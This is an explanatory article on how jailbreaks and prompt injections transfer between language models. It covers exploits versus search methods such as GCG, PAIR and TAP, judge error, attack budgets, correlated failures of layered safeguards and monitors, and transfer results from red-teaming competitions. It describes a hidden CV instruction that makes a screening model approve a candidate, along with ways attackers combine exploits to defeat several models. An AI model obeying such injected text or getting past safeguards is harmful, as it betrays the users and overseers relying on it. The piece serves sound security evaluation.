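# Transfer of a specific exploit versus shared susceptibility to an attack method

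## Specific exploits, attack methods and how success is counted

Companies that offer large language models as chat assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as help with weapons or fraud, and attackers look for inputs that get round this training. An input that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's, so anyone who builds with more than one model needs to know how far the models' weaknesses overlap. A firm may have one provider's model check the output of another's, or put the same question to several models and act only where they agree, hoping that the models will not all fail together. However, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Whether the firm's hope is reasonable depends on which of two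 meanings "the same attack" has.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and injected instructions

A chat model begins as a program trained to predict the next piece of text on a vast amount of internet writing, from which it picks up harmful abilities as well as useful ones. Developers then usually adjust it in two stages, which NIST describes. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on a smaller set of ideal answers. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns by trial and error to produce answers that score well. Refusal training is the part of this work in which the examples and scores favour declining harmful requests.

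For some years, models were trained either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) showed that this approach could be brittle. Given two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, OpenAI's o3 model answered the one worded as an engineering problem and refused the one that mentioned lighting the charge from a distance. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer receives no reward however useful it is, and a safe partial answer can receive more than a bare refusal. This makes measurement harder. A model that describes car theft in general terms but withholds the practical detail has neither refused nor failed, and a program that only looks for stock refusal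 phrases will misclassify its answer.

A jailbreak is an input meant to get past these restrictions, and the attacker is the user who enters it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, uses the word for adversarial prompts meant to get around refusal training and get harmful help from the model.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker and the user are different people. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for the user, such as an email, a web page or a code file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so, making the recruiter the victim.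 The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and enforces no boundary between them. Refusal training is also a poor fit for the problem, since approving a CV is an ordinary task and is wrong here because the instruction came from the candidate instead of the recruiter.

### An exploit and the method that found it

An exploit is one specific input that makes a model do what it should refuse or ignore. An attack method is a procedure that searches for exploits, with its settings and budget fixed in advance. An exploit found on one model works on another only if both share the weakness it uses. A method may still succeed against both models when no single exploit works on both, because it can find a different exploit for each.

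Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the distinction formally. An exploit comes from a transformation τ that turns a plain harmful request *P* into an altered one, *P*′. A method 𝒯 takes a model *L*₀ to work on, a set of requests *D*₀ and a judge *J*₀ that recognises success, and it returns a set of such transformations:

𝒯(*L*₀, *D*₀, *J*₀) = {τ₁, …, τ_K}

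The attack is direct if *L*₀ is also the model under attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the transformations on one model (the source model) and then tries them on another (the target model).

Two models can therefore share a vulnerability in the sense that the same input works on both, or in the sense that the same search finds a working input for each. A test for a shared exploit gives model B the exact input that broke model A. A test for shared susceptibility to a method runs the method again with B in place of *L*₀ and checks whether it finds any input that breaks B, even one unlike the input that broke A.

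An exploit found on model A may fail on model B even though a fresh search would break B quickly. An exploit from A can also work on B when the search that found it cannot run on B. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), for example, uses a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, to find a string of text that pushes the model towards complying. It cannot run directly on a model whose owner keeps the weights secret, but an attacker can run it on an open model and use the resulting string on the closed one, which is why NIST treats openly released models as a way into closed ones. Other methods need only the ability to send prompts and read replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt and rewrites it based on the target's response. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra,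 Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), which adds branching, so that the attacker model tries several rewrites at each step and an evaluator model discards the weak ones.

NIST calls an attack "transferable" if it affects models beyond the one it was found on. It has no term for a technique that breaks many models using a different input each time, though it notes that techniques for getting around restrictions often work on different kinds of models.

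OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against both specific exploits and an attack method. The first test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. In the second, adaptive attackers conversed with the model under test and changed their approach according to its answers. Astra beat its predecessors on both. Its margin on the fixed set should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI attributes the older models' lower scores to the prompts being designed to break earlier models. However, half of those prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned that attacker's habits.

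### Behaviours, judges and budgets

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of behaviours, on which an attack succeeds. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate depends as much on the procedure used to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and the sampling method as it does on the model. Changing any of these can therefore change the rate even when the model stays the same.

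A behaviour is one harmful request or action that the attacker tries to obtain. Chao and colleagues used a standard list of 100, with ten in each of ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. For prompt injection, a behaviour is usually an action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 behaviours. In one, the attacker tries to make an assistant that sorts email mark a message about a critical deadline as read. Lists of behaviours vary in quality. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 "harmful" requests included questions about how the subscription model of adult websites works. They also judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in question for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. If two models both answer such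 questions, that does not show that they share a weakness.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. In the injection competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and for most behaviours a model also scored whether the agent's final message hid the attack from the user. Judges of jailbreaks usually have to assess text, and they make many mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases, but flagged 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. The researchers preferred the classifier Llama Guard because it flagged only 7% of the harmless cases, and accepted that it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. If Llama Guard's error rates were the same in a larger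 experiment, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 30%.

An error of that kind would do little damage to a comparison if it fell equally on every model. It need not. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is then

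TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, the attack's true success rate is 50% on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. Judge error can also make two models appear to share a failure, if both respond to a request in a harmless way that the judge misreads as compliance.

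An attack method's budget is the number of queries, or the amount of computing or money, it may use on one target. A claim that a model resisted an attack means little unless the attacker's budget is known. PAIR's budget was 30 parallel conversations of at most three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per behaviour. Chao and colleagues gave GCG 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 queries.

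VentureBeat reported that in published tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 85% within ten attempts. The lower rate after 200 suggests that the injection succeeded easily in some cases and hardly ever in others. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%, so a success rate should be reported along with whether the target was the bare model or the whole product.

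In a constrained coding environment, the same attack on the same model failed all 200 times. Such a result is good evidence against a common weakness but poor evidence against a rare one. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, treated as independent, that produced no harmful responses. This result multiplies the odds that the model fails on one in 200 prompts, rather than one in 100, by nearly 14. It multiplies the odds that the model fails on one in 2,000 prompts, rather than one in 1,000, by only about 1.3, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence.

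### Rates per attempt and per behaviour

Suppose that testers try five behaviours on two models, with 20 attempts at each behaviour on each model. The numbers here are invented.

| | Successes on model A | Successes on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 1 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Behaviour 2 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Behaviour 3 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Behaviour 4 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Behaviour 5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
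| **Rate per attempt** | **10%** | **4%** |
| **Rate per behaviour** | **20%** | **80%** |

A looks more than twice as vulnerable as B when successes are counted per attempt, but B looks four times as vulnerable as A when they are counted per behaviour. Both rates correctly describe the same 200 attempts. The rate per attempt is useful for estimating how many of a stream of casual attacks will succeed. The rate per behaviour matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, since they need only one success on a behaviour.

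In the injection competition, the gap between models depended on how success was counted. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of 17 to 1. At least one attack succeeded for 13 of 37 behaviours on Opus and for all 37 on Gemini, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The rate per attempt also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the reply, and submit the attack for judging only if that seemed worthwhile. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 tries, which gives 3.2% across the 13 models. Dividing by the 67,634 submitted attacks would give 12.8%.

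Published comparisons have gone wrong by mixing such counts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a method that varied the model's sampling settings scored 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. They also gave a smaller Llama 2 model the 160 requests mentioned above, unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Repeating a request is therefore an attack method in itself, and a more sophisticated method improves on it only if it succeeds more often with the same number of responses.

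Even well-matched rates don't show whether two models fail on the same behaviours. In the invented table, both models fell on behaviour 1, but the bottom two rows don't show this. The same rates of 20% and 80% over five behaviours could occur with no overlap, if A had fallen only on behaviour 5, which B withstood. To find out whether models fail together, testers have to keep the result for each behaviour on each model, and few published rates include that record.

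## What the claim that models fail independently can mean

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) gives the usual argument for combining defences, which is that the mistakes of different guardrails are "likely to be uncorrelated". Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that stacking safety techniques would add no protection if they all had exactly the same failure modes.

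Software engineers had the same hope for backup programs, and Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, complain that this hope led engineers to overuse the word "independent". People wrote of independent teams building independent versions of a program, which would then fail independently. Only independent failure has a formal definition, and it does not follow from the independence of the teams or the versions. Likewise, two models from rival companies are independent products, but we can't infer from that how often they fail together.

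### Joint failure on one input

Two events are statistically independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If model 1 fails on an input with probability *p*₁ and model 2 with probability *p*₂, independence means that both fail with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Two independent programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that real pairs of programs failed together much more often than this in experiments, though the pairs were still a lot more reliable on average than single programs.

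The correlation ρ measures the departure from independence. Score each model 1 if it fails on the input and 0 if it does not. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both models fail, minus *p*₁*p*₂. The standard deviation of each score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Since ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, rearranging gives an identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to AI safeguards:

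P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose that each model fails on 10% of inputs, and that ρ is the correlation between their failures. Both models then fail on a fraction 0.01 + 0.09ρ of inputs, which is 1% if ρ = 0 and 5.5% if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the second model still stops 45% of what gets past the first, but a firm that assumed independence would have expected it to stop 90%. At ρ = 1 it stops nothing. A negative correlation would be better than independence, and at ρ of about −0.11 these two models would never fail together.

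*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often pairs of safeguards missed the same harmful actions, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a production database. Two language models that judged whether to block each action missed 10.5% each and 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. By the identity, their failures have a correlation of about 0.43. A language-model judge and a set of fixed text-matching rules missed 10.5% and 13.4% separately and 1.3% together, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

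If two models have different failure rates, the correlation ρ between their failures can be low even when every input that breaks the stronger model also breaks the weaker one. With *p*₁ as the smaller failure rate and *p*₂ as the larger, ρ cannot exceed √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)/(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))), the value it takes under this complete overlap. If one model fails on 10% of inputs and the other on 50%, that maximum is 0.33. Testers should report the joint failure rate and each model's failure rate alongside ρ.

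Chen (2026) stresses in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and model A fails on inputs 1 and 2 while model B fails on inputs 1 and 3. If model C fails on inputs 1 and 4, all three models fail together a quarter of the time. If C fails on inputs 2 and 3 instead, the three never fail together. Every pair has zero correlation in both cases, so showing that three models fail independently requires counting how often all three fail together.

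### What is random and who chooses the input

The identity needs probabilities, which exist only if something is random. That can be the input, drawn from a list or from a product's traffic; the response, since a chat model can answer the same prompt differently each time; the attack method, which often starts from random choices; or the training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts to 150 small models, some of which differed only in the random seed of a training stage. They took 20 responses from each model to each prompt and compared the models' non-refusal rates on each prompt. The prompts came from public collections, so nobody had tuned them to these models.

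Failures can be independent with respect to one source of randomness and dependent with respect to another. Littlewood and Strigini show this for intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for attacks. Let detector A miss a specific attack *x* with probability θ_A(*x*) and detector B miss it with probability θ_B(*x*), and suppose that for this one attack the two misses are independent. If the next attack *X* is random, then

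P(both miss *X*) = *Q*_A*Q*_B + cov(θ_A(*X*), θ_B(*X*)),

where *Q*_A and *Q*_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss.

The same holds for chat models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the prompts on a list each break each of two models 19% of the time, and the other half do so 1% of the time. Each model then fails 10% of the time on average. A tester who repeats any one prompt will find that the models fail independently. A tester who draws prompts from the whole list will find that both fail on 1.81% of draws, nearly twice the 1% that independence predicts. The two models' failure rates for each prompt correlate perfectly, but ρ, the correlation between their failures on individual draws, is only 0.09. The correlations that Chang and colleagues report are between rates for each prompt, so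 they cannot be used directly in the joint-failure identity.

It also matters who chooses the input. Yang's figures describe a fixed collection of actions not adapted to the judges or the rules, and Yang warns against reading them as a worst case. Even without an attacker, the text-matching rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a part of the collection they had not been written for. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that the older theory of backup components assumes a fixed, though unknown, distribution of demands, whereas an attacker who can see what the safeguards have in common will change the distribution to exploit it.

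Correlation between vulnerabilities may not matter if the attacker is strong enough. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) models attacks on networks that run several versions of the same software. In its model, assuming that vulnerabilities are independent overstated the effort an attack would take. But when the attacker could exploit any vulnerability, the network was no less secure at a correlation of 0.5 than at 0.

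Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one leaderboard, models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. This figure measures how often two wrong answers match on ordinary questions, which weren't chosen to defeat the models. It doesn't measure the chance that both models are wrong or the chance that an attacker can break both.

Finally, the claim has to specify whether the models receive the same input. Two complete versions might read as follows:

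- For a prompt drawn at random from a given list and sent unchanged to both models, with one response from each, the probability that both comply is the product of their separate probabilities.
- For a behaviour drawn at random from a given list, when a given attack method searches afresh against each model with a given budget, the probability that it breaks both is the product of its separate success rates.

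Either can be true while the other is false.

### One input for every model or one input for each

The difference between these two versions is partly a matter of logic, and it is easiest to see without probabilities. Fix one behaviour, and write Breaks(*m*, *x*) if input *x* makes model *m* carry it out. Because responses vary, a tester must first decide what counts as breaking a model, for instance at least one success in 20 responses. Three statements are then easy to confuse:

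- **Transfer:** an exploit found on A works on B. If *a* is the exploit that the search on A returned, then Breaks(A, *a*) and Breaks(B, *a*).
- **Joint exploit:** some single input breaks every model. In symbols, ∃*x* ∀*m* Breaks(*m*, *x*), where ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".
- **Separate exploits:** for each model, some input breaks it. In symbols, ∀*m* ∃*x* Breaks(*m*, *x*).

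For two models, transfer implies a joint exploit, because the input *a* breaks both. For a larger set, transfer implies a joint exploit only if *a* breaks every model. A joint exploit implies separate exploits, because the same input can serve as the exploit for each model.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Each model may have its own exploit even if no single input breaks them all. A joint exploit can also exist without transfer. Suppose that input *x* breaks only A and input *z* breaks both A and B. If a tester searches for exploits on A and stops at *x*, that exploit will fail on B, and the tester will never see *z*.

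If *a* fails on B, there may still be a joint exploit. If no input breaks B, there is no joint exploit and nothing can transfer to B. No tester can try every input, so a failed search shows only that a particular method found nothing within its budget. A successful search is conclusive, provided that the judge was right.

A second model may add no protection even when the two models fail independently. Suppose that, for every behaviour, the attacker can find a separate exploit for each model. Then *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 1, and the probability that both fail is 1 × 1 = 1. The failures satisfy the definition of independence, although their correlation is undefined because neither result varies.

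### Three quantities that testers can measure

Alotaibi and Ahmed define three quantities for a set of safeguards. They place seven safeguards around one open-weight chat model, including a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, and two detectors that read the chat model's internal activity. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all seven and the chat model then gives a harmful response.

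| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | Searches separately against each safeguard | Whether the same behaviours are obtainable past each one |
| Failure on a shared input | Sends the same prompt to both safeguards | Whether both let that prompt through |
| Success against the assembled system | Searches against all the safeguards working together | How often the whole system fails |

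To measure shared vulnerability by behaviour, testers attack each safeguard in turn, record which behaviours they obtained, and compare the lists. Two matching entries may come from prompts that have nothing in common, even though the comparison resembles the natural reading of "do they fail together?". Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured this quantity and described it as failure "on the same inputs". The joint-failure identity predicts what happens to a single prompt only if the testers measured both failures on that prompt.

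Two safeguards can be vulnerable on many of the same behaviours but rarely fail on the same prompt. A prompt has to be fluent to pass a filter for improbable text, but fluency does not help it pass a guard model that classifies prompts by meaning. An attacker may therefore beat each safeguard on every behaviour, each time with a prompt that the other would have caught.

Conversely, two safeguards can fail on the same prompts even when searches against them succeed on different behaviours. Suppose a search with a small budget finds one prompt for each of behaviours 1 to 5 that gets past one safeguard, and a second search happens to find one for each of behaviours 6 to 10 that gets past another. The two lists of behaviours do not overlap, but all ten prompts may still work on both safeguards.

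Neither measurement is enough to predict how well the assembled system will resist attack. The system may be stronger than the separate results suggest, because a single prompt has to get past every safeguard. But it may also be weaker, because some safeguards rewrite the prompt or add instructions to it, which changes what the later ones see, and because an attacker who can test prompts on the whole system may find some that no separate search produced. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of six safeguards, the assembled system failed on 57% of behaviours, compared with the 47% predicted from the overlap of the separate results.

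The definitions also apply to sets of whole models if "the safeguard lets the attack through" becomes "the model carries out the behaviour", but the numbers do not carry over. All seven safeguards surround the same chat model, and in the main tests a request that this model readily answered was usually also easy to get past six of them. The seventh, the guard model, blocked nearly every attack. Separate chat models are trained separately and may differ in what they readily answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed's system also blocks a request if any one safeguard rejects it, whereas a product built from several models may combine their outputs differently.

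### Four arrangements of several models

The quantity a firm should measure depends on how an attacker can reach its models and how many the attacker needs to break.

| Arrangement | What the attacker needs | Quantity that governs |
|---|---|---|
| All models read one input, and all must be fooled | One input that breaks every model | Failure on a shared input for attacks prepared elsewhere, or success against the assembled system if the attacker can tune the input |
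| Separate deployments meet the same malicious page | One page that breaks as many models as possible | Failure on a shared input |
| The attacker addresses models one by one and must break all of them | An input for each model | Shared vulnerability by behaviour after separate searches |
| Breaking any one model is enough | One input for one model | Success against the assembled system, which is at least as high as for the weakest model |

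The first arrangement is a panel, for example three models that must all approve a payment before an agent can make it. If the attacker sends prompts collected elsewhere, the identity applies directly to two models, and for three the firm should count how often all of them fail together. If the attacker can try prompts on the panel and revise them, the firm can learn little from past failures on a fixed list and has to let testers attack the whole panel. It also has to do this if one model reads another's summary of the request, because the models no longer read the same input.

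In the second arrangement, several companies run agents on different models, and all the agents visit a web page that contains an injected instruction. No company's safety depends on another's model. The average number of compromised agents depends only on how often each model fails on such pages, not on how correlated the failures are. The correlation determines whether the agents fail one at a time or all at once, which matters to an insurer or to a public body worried about many services failing on the same day.

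Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, the internet's 13 root name servers, which are meant to keep the service running as long as one of them works. Placing them far apart protects against fire and physical attack, but not against a software defect that lets an attacker into all of them.

One page can also hold several passages, each written for a different model. If the passages do not interfere with one another, an attacker who has only a separate exploit for each model can combine them into one that works on all the models. In that case, a single exploit's failure to transfer is less reassuring than it seems.

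In the third arrangement, the attacker has a private exchange with each model. For example, a fraudster might need approval from three companies' assistants, each of which sees only its own conversation. Testing whether one exploit transfers between models would miss this danger, so testers have to rerun the attack method on each model.

Diversity can still add to the attacker's work here. If every root name server has its own well-chosen password, guessing them all takes 13 times the effort of guessing one. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) modelled an attacker searching for the encryption keys of a machine's communication channels, where effort spent on one channel did not help find the key to another. Needing two different keys doubled the effort required to guarantee success. They note that this could change if the first key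 gave information that helped to find the second. An attacker who learns from the first model which attack method works has gained similar information, so a claim about this arrangement should give the attacker's total budget as well as the budget for each model.

In the fourth arrangement, several models might hold the same confidential document, and the attacker can ask any of them for it. The probability that at least one of two models fails is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both fail). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ stay the same, a higher P(both fail) therefore makes this system safer, which is the opposite of its effect on a panel.

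One system can belong to more than one arrangement, depending on the type of error. Yang notes that a harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, while one layer's mistake is enough to block a harmless action. An attacker may therefore find it hard to make a panel approve a payment but easy to make it refuse one.

The machine that Gashi and colleagues studied has three channels. An attacker needs two of the three keys to forge a command, but any one key is enough to read confidential data. Suppose five encryption products are on sale and one has a secret, fatal flaw. If the designers choose one product at random for all three channels, an attacker who knows of the flaw has a 20% chance of being able to both forge commands and read data. If they use three different products, the flaw can affect at most one channel, so the attacker cannot use it to forge commands, but the chance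 of being able to read data rises to 60%.

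## Testing whether a specific exploit works on other models

A single input can reach several models, as when a panel of models reads the same text or many agents visit the same malicious web page. To find out how often such an input would break more than one model, testers send exploits that worked on one model to the others unchanged.

### The transfer table

A full test has four steps:

1. Attack each source model and keep the inputs that succeed, noting which behaviour each one obtained.
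2. Repeat every exploit on the model it came from. The share that work again is the replay rate.
3. Send every exploit, without changing a word, to each target model. Use the same number of attempts, sampling settings and judge as in step 2.
4. Enter the results in a table with a row for each source model and a column for each target.

With invented numbers, a table for two models might look like this:

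| | Tried on model A | Tried on model B |
|---|---|---|
| **100 exploits from A** | 40% | 30% |
| **100 exploits from B** | 10% | 90% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the replay rates, and the other cells hold the transfer rates. A's exploits work 40% of the time on A and 30% of the time on B, so they are three-quarters as effective on B as on the model they came from. The 30% rate alone would make this transfer look weak. B's exploits are only one-ninth as effective on A as on B.

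A replay rate can fall below 100% because the model's responses to the same prompt vary, the judge wrongly counted the original response as a success, or the provider has since changed the model. Testers who run steps 2 and 3 at the same time won't mistake a change in the source model for a failure to transfer.

A replay test also has to use the text that the other models will receive. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for attacks among the numbers that represent words inside an open model, then converted those attacks into text that a user could type. The conversion alone cut the average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%.

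### Which exploits enter the set

An input that succeeded once may have done so by chance. Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of breaking model A on any attempt, and the same chance of breaking model B. A tester who tries each prompt once on A will collect about 100 exploits. If each exploit is then tried once more on both models, about ten will work on A and about ten on B. A tester who tries them only on B may wrongly conclude that the models have little in common, even though they are equally vulnerable to every prompt.

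Chang and colleagues dealt with this problem in their study of 150 small models by splitting the 20 responses they had for each prompt. They used half of the first model's responses to select the 10% of prompts that succeeded against it most often, and the other half to measure how often those prompts worked. The same prompts worked 92% as often on a second model with different pretraining data.

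They also applied a stricter test to the same models. Of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten, only 58.7% did so on a model with different pretraining data. The two results are compatible, because a prompt whose success rate falls from 95% to 85% fails the strict test but hardly affects the average. It is fairer to compare the 58.7% with 75.0% than with 100%, because 75.0% was the result even between two copies of one pretrained model that differed only in the order of their later training examples.

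Some researchers test only their best exploits on other models. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and selected the 40 attacks that drew the most harmful responses. Unchanged, these worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures show what an attacker can achieve by choosing the best results of a search, and a random sample of the successful attacks might do worse. With only 40 exploits, the difference between the two Claude models is a single exploit.

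In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that transfer depends partly on how strong the jailbreak is against its source model. However, the search that succeeds most often on the source model may not produce the exploits that transfer best. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of their search on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and the version that broke this model more often did worse on every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, its attacks succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the other version. Averaged over both versions, success rates on the nine targets that Wu and colleagues highlight ranged from 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60.6% on Qwen3.5-9B.

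### How many samples and which judge

The number of attempts can matter more than the choice of exploits. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A tester who allowed ten attempts on the target model but only one on the model the exploits came from could easily find that they worked better on the target.

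Judge errors can make two models appear to share a failure, and they can also let useless prompts into the set of exploits. Such prompts will usually fail on replay and on every target, which lowers both the replay rate and the transfer rate. The errors can be large. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the average success rate was 52.8% according to the main judge, but fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels.

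A judge that misclassifies one model's responses more often than other models' will distort all the results for that model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method.

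### Results from 2023 to 2025

The best-known early transfer result is in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the GCG search method. They ran GCG on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco with 25 harmful requests, added the resulting suffixes to the end of 388 other requests, and sent these to commercial models.

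| Success rate over 388 requests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, so its numbers, the most striking in the table, are not success rates for one exploit. The PaLM 2 column isn't comparable with the others. Zou and colleagues checked eight PaLM 2 responses per request and counted a success if any was harmful, while for the GPT and Claude models they used settings meant to give the same response every time. If every request had the same chance of success per response, PaLM 2's 36.1% would correspond to 5.4%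 for a single response. The single-response rate could be anywhere from 5.4% to 36.1%, depending on how much the requests differed.

These figures are also not transfer rates in the strict sense, because the suffix may have failed even against its source model on some of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues also noticed that transfer could decline if they let the search run too long, so when the tester stops the search is another choice to report.

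The single suffix in the third row worked on nearly half the requests with GPT-3.5 and almost none with Claude 2. Meade and colleagues (2025, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*) later tested similar suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reported that 15% to 50% of the attacks on AI agents in an earlier Gray Swan competition worked on other models.

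### The 2026 prompt injection competition

The models in those early tests are now obsolete. A fuller transfer table, mostly for models released in 2025, comes from the injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

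Of the 41 behaviours, 18 involved agents that call software tools, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a graphical interface. Participants could read the conversation up to the point where the agent would reach their text, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause. They controlled one fixed part of what the agent read, such as the body of an email, and the agent then took a single turn. The organisers asked for providers' extra filters to be switched off. These conditions favour the attacker, so similar attacks on finished products should succeed less often.

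For the transfer test, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two additional models, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering. Models that can't process images received only the 2,449 attacks that did not need them. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

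Each of these averages includes replays as well as transfers, because the organisers left a model's own exploits in its column. At least half of Opus's own 44 exploits worked on it again, so they account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against it. Exploits from other models therefore worked on Opus no more than about 1.7% of the time.

The averages also depend on how many exploits each model contributed, from 44 for Opus to 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rows of the table are more informative:

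| Source of the exploits | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (replay) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 in all | 1–5% | Above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by CAISI, the US institute that took part, reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around.

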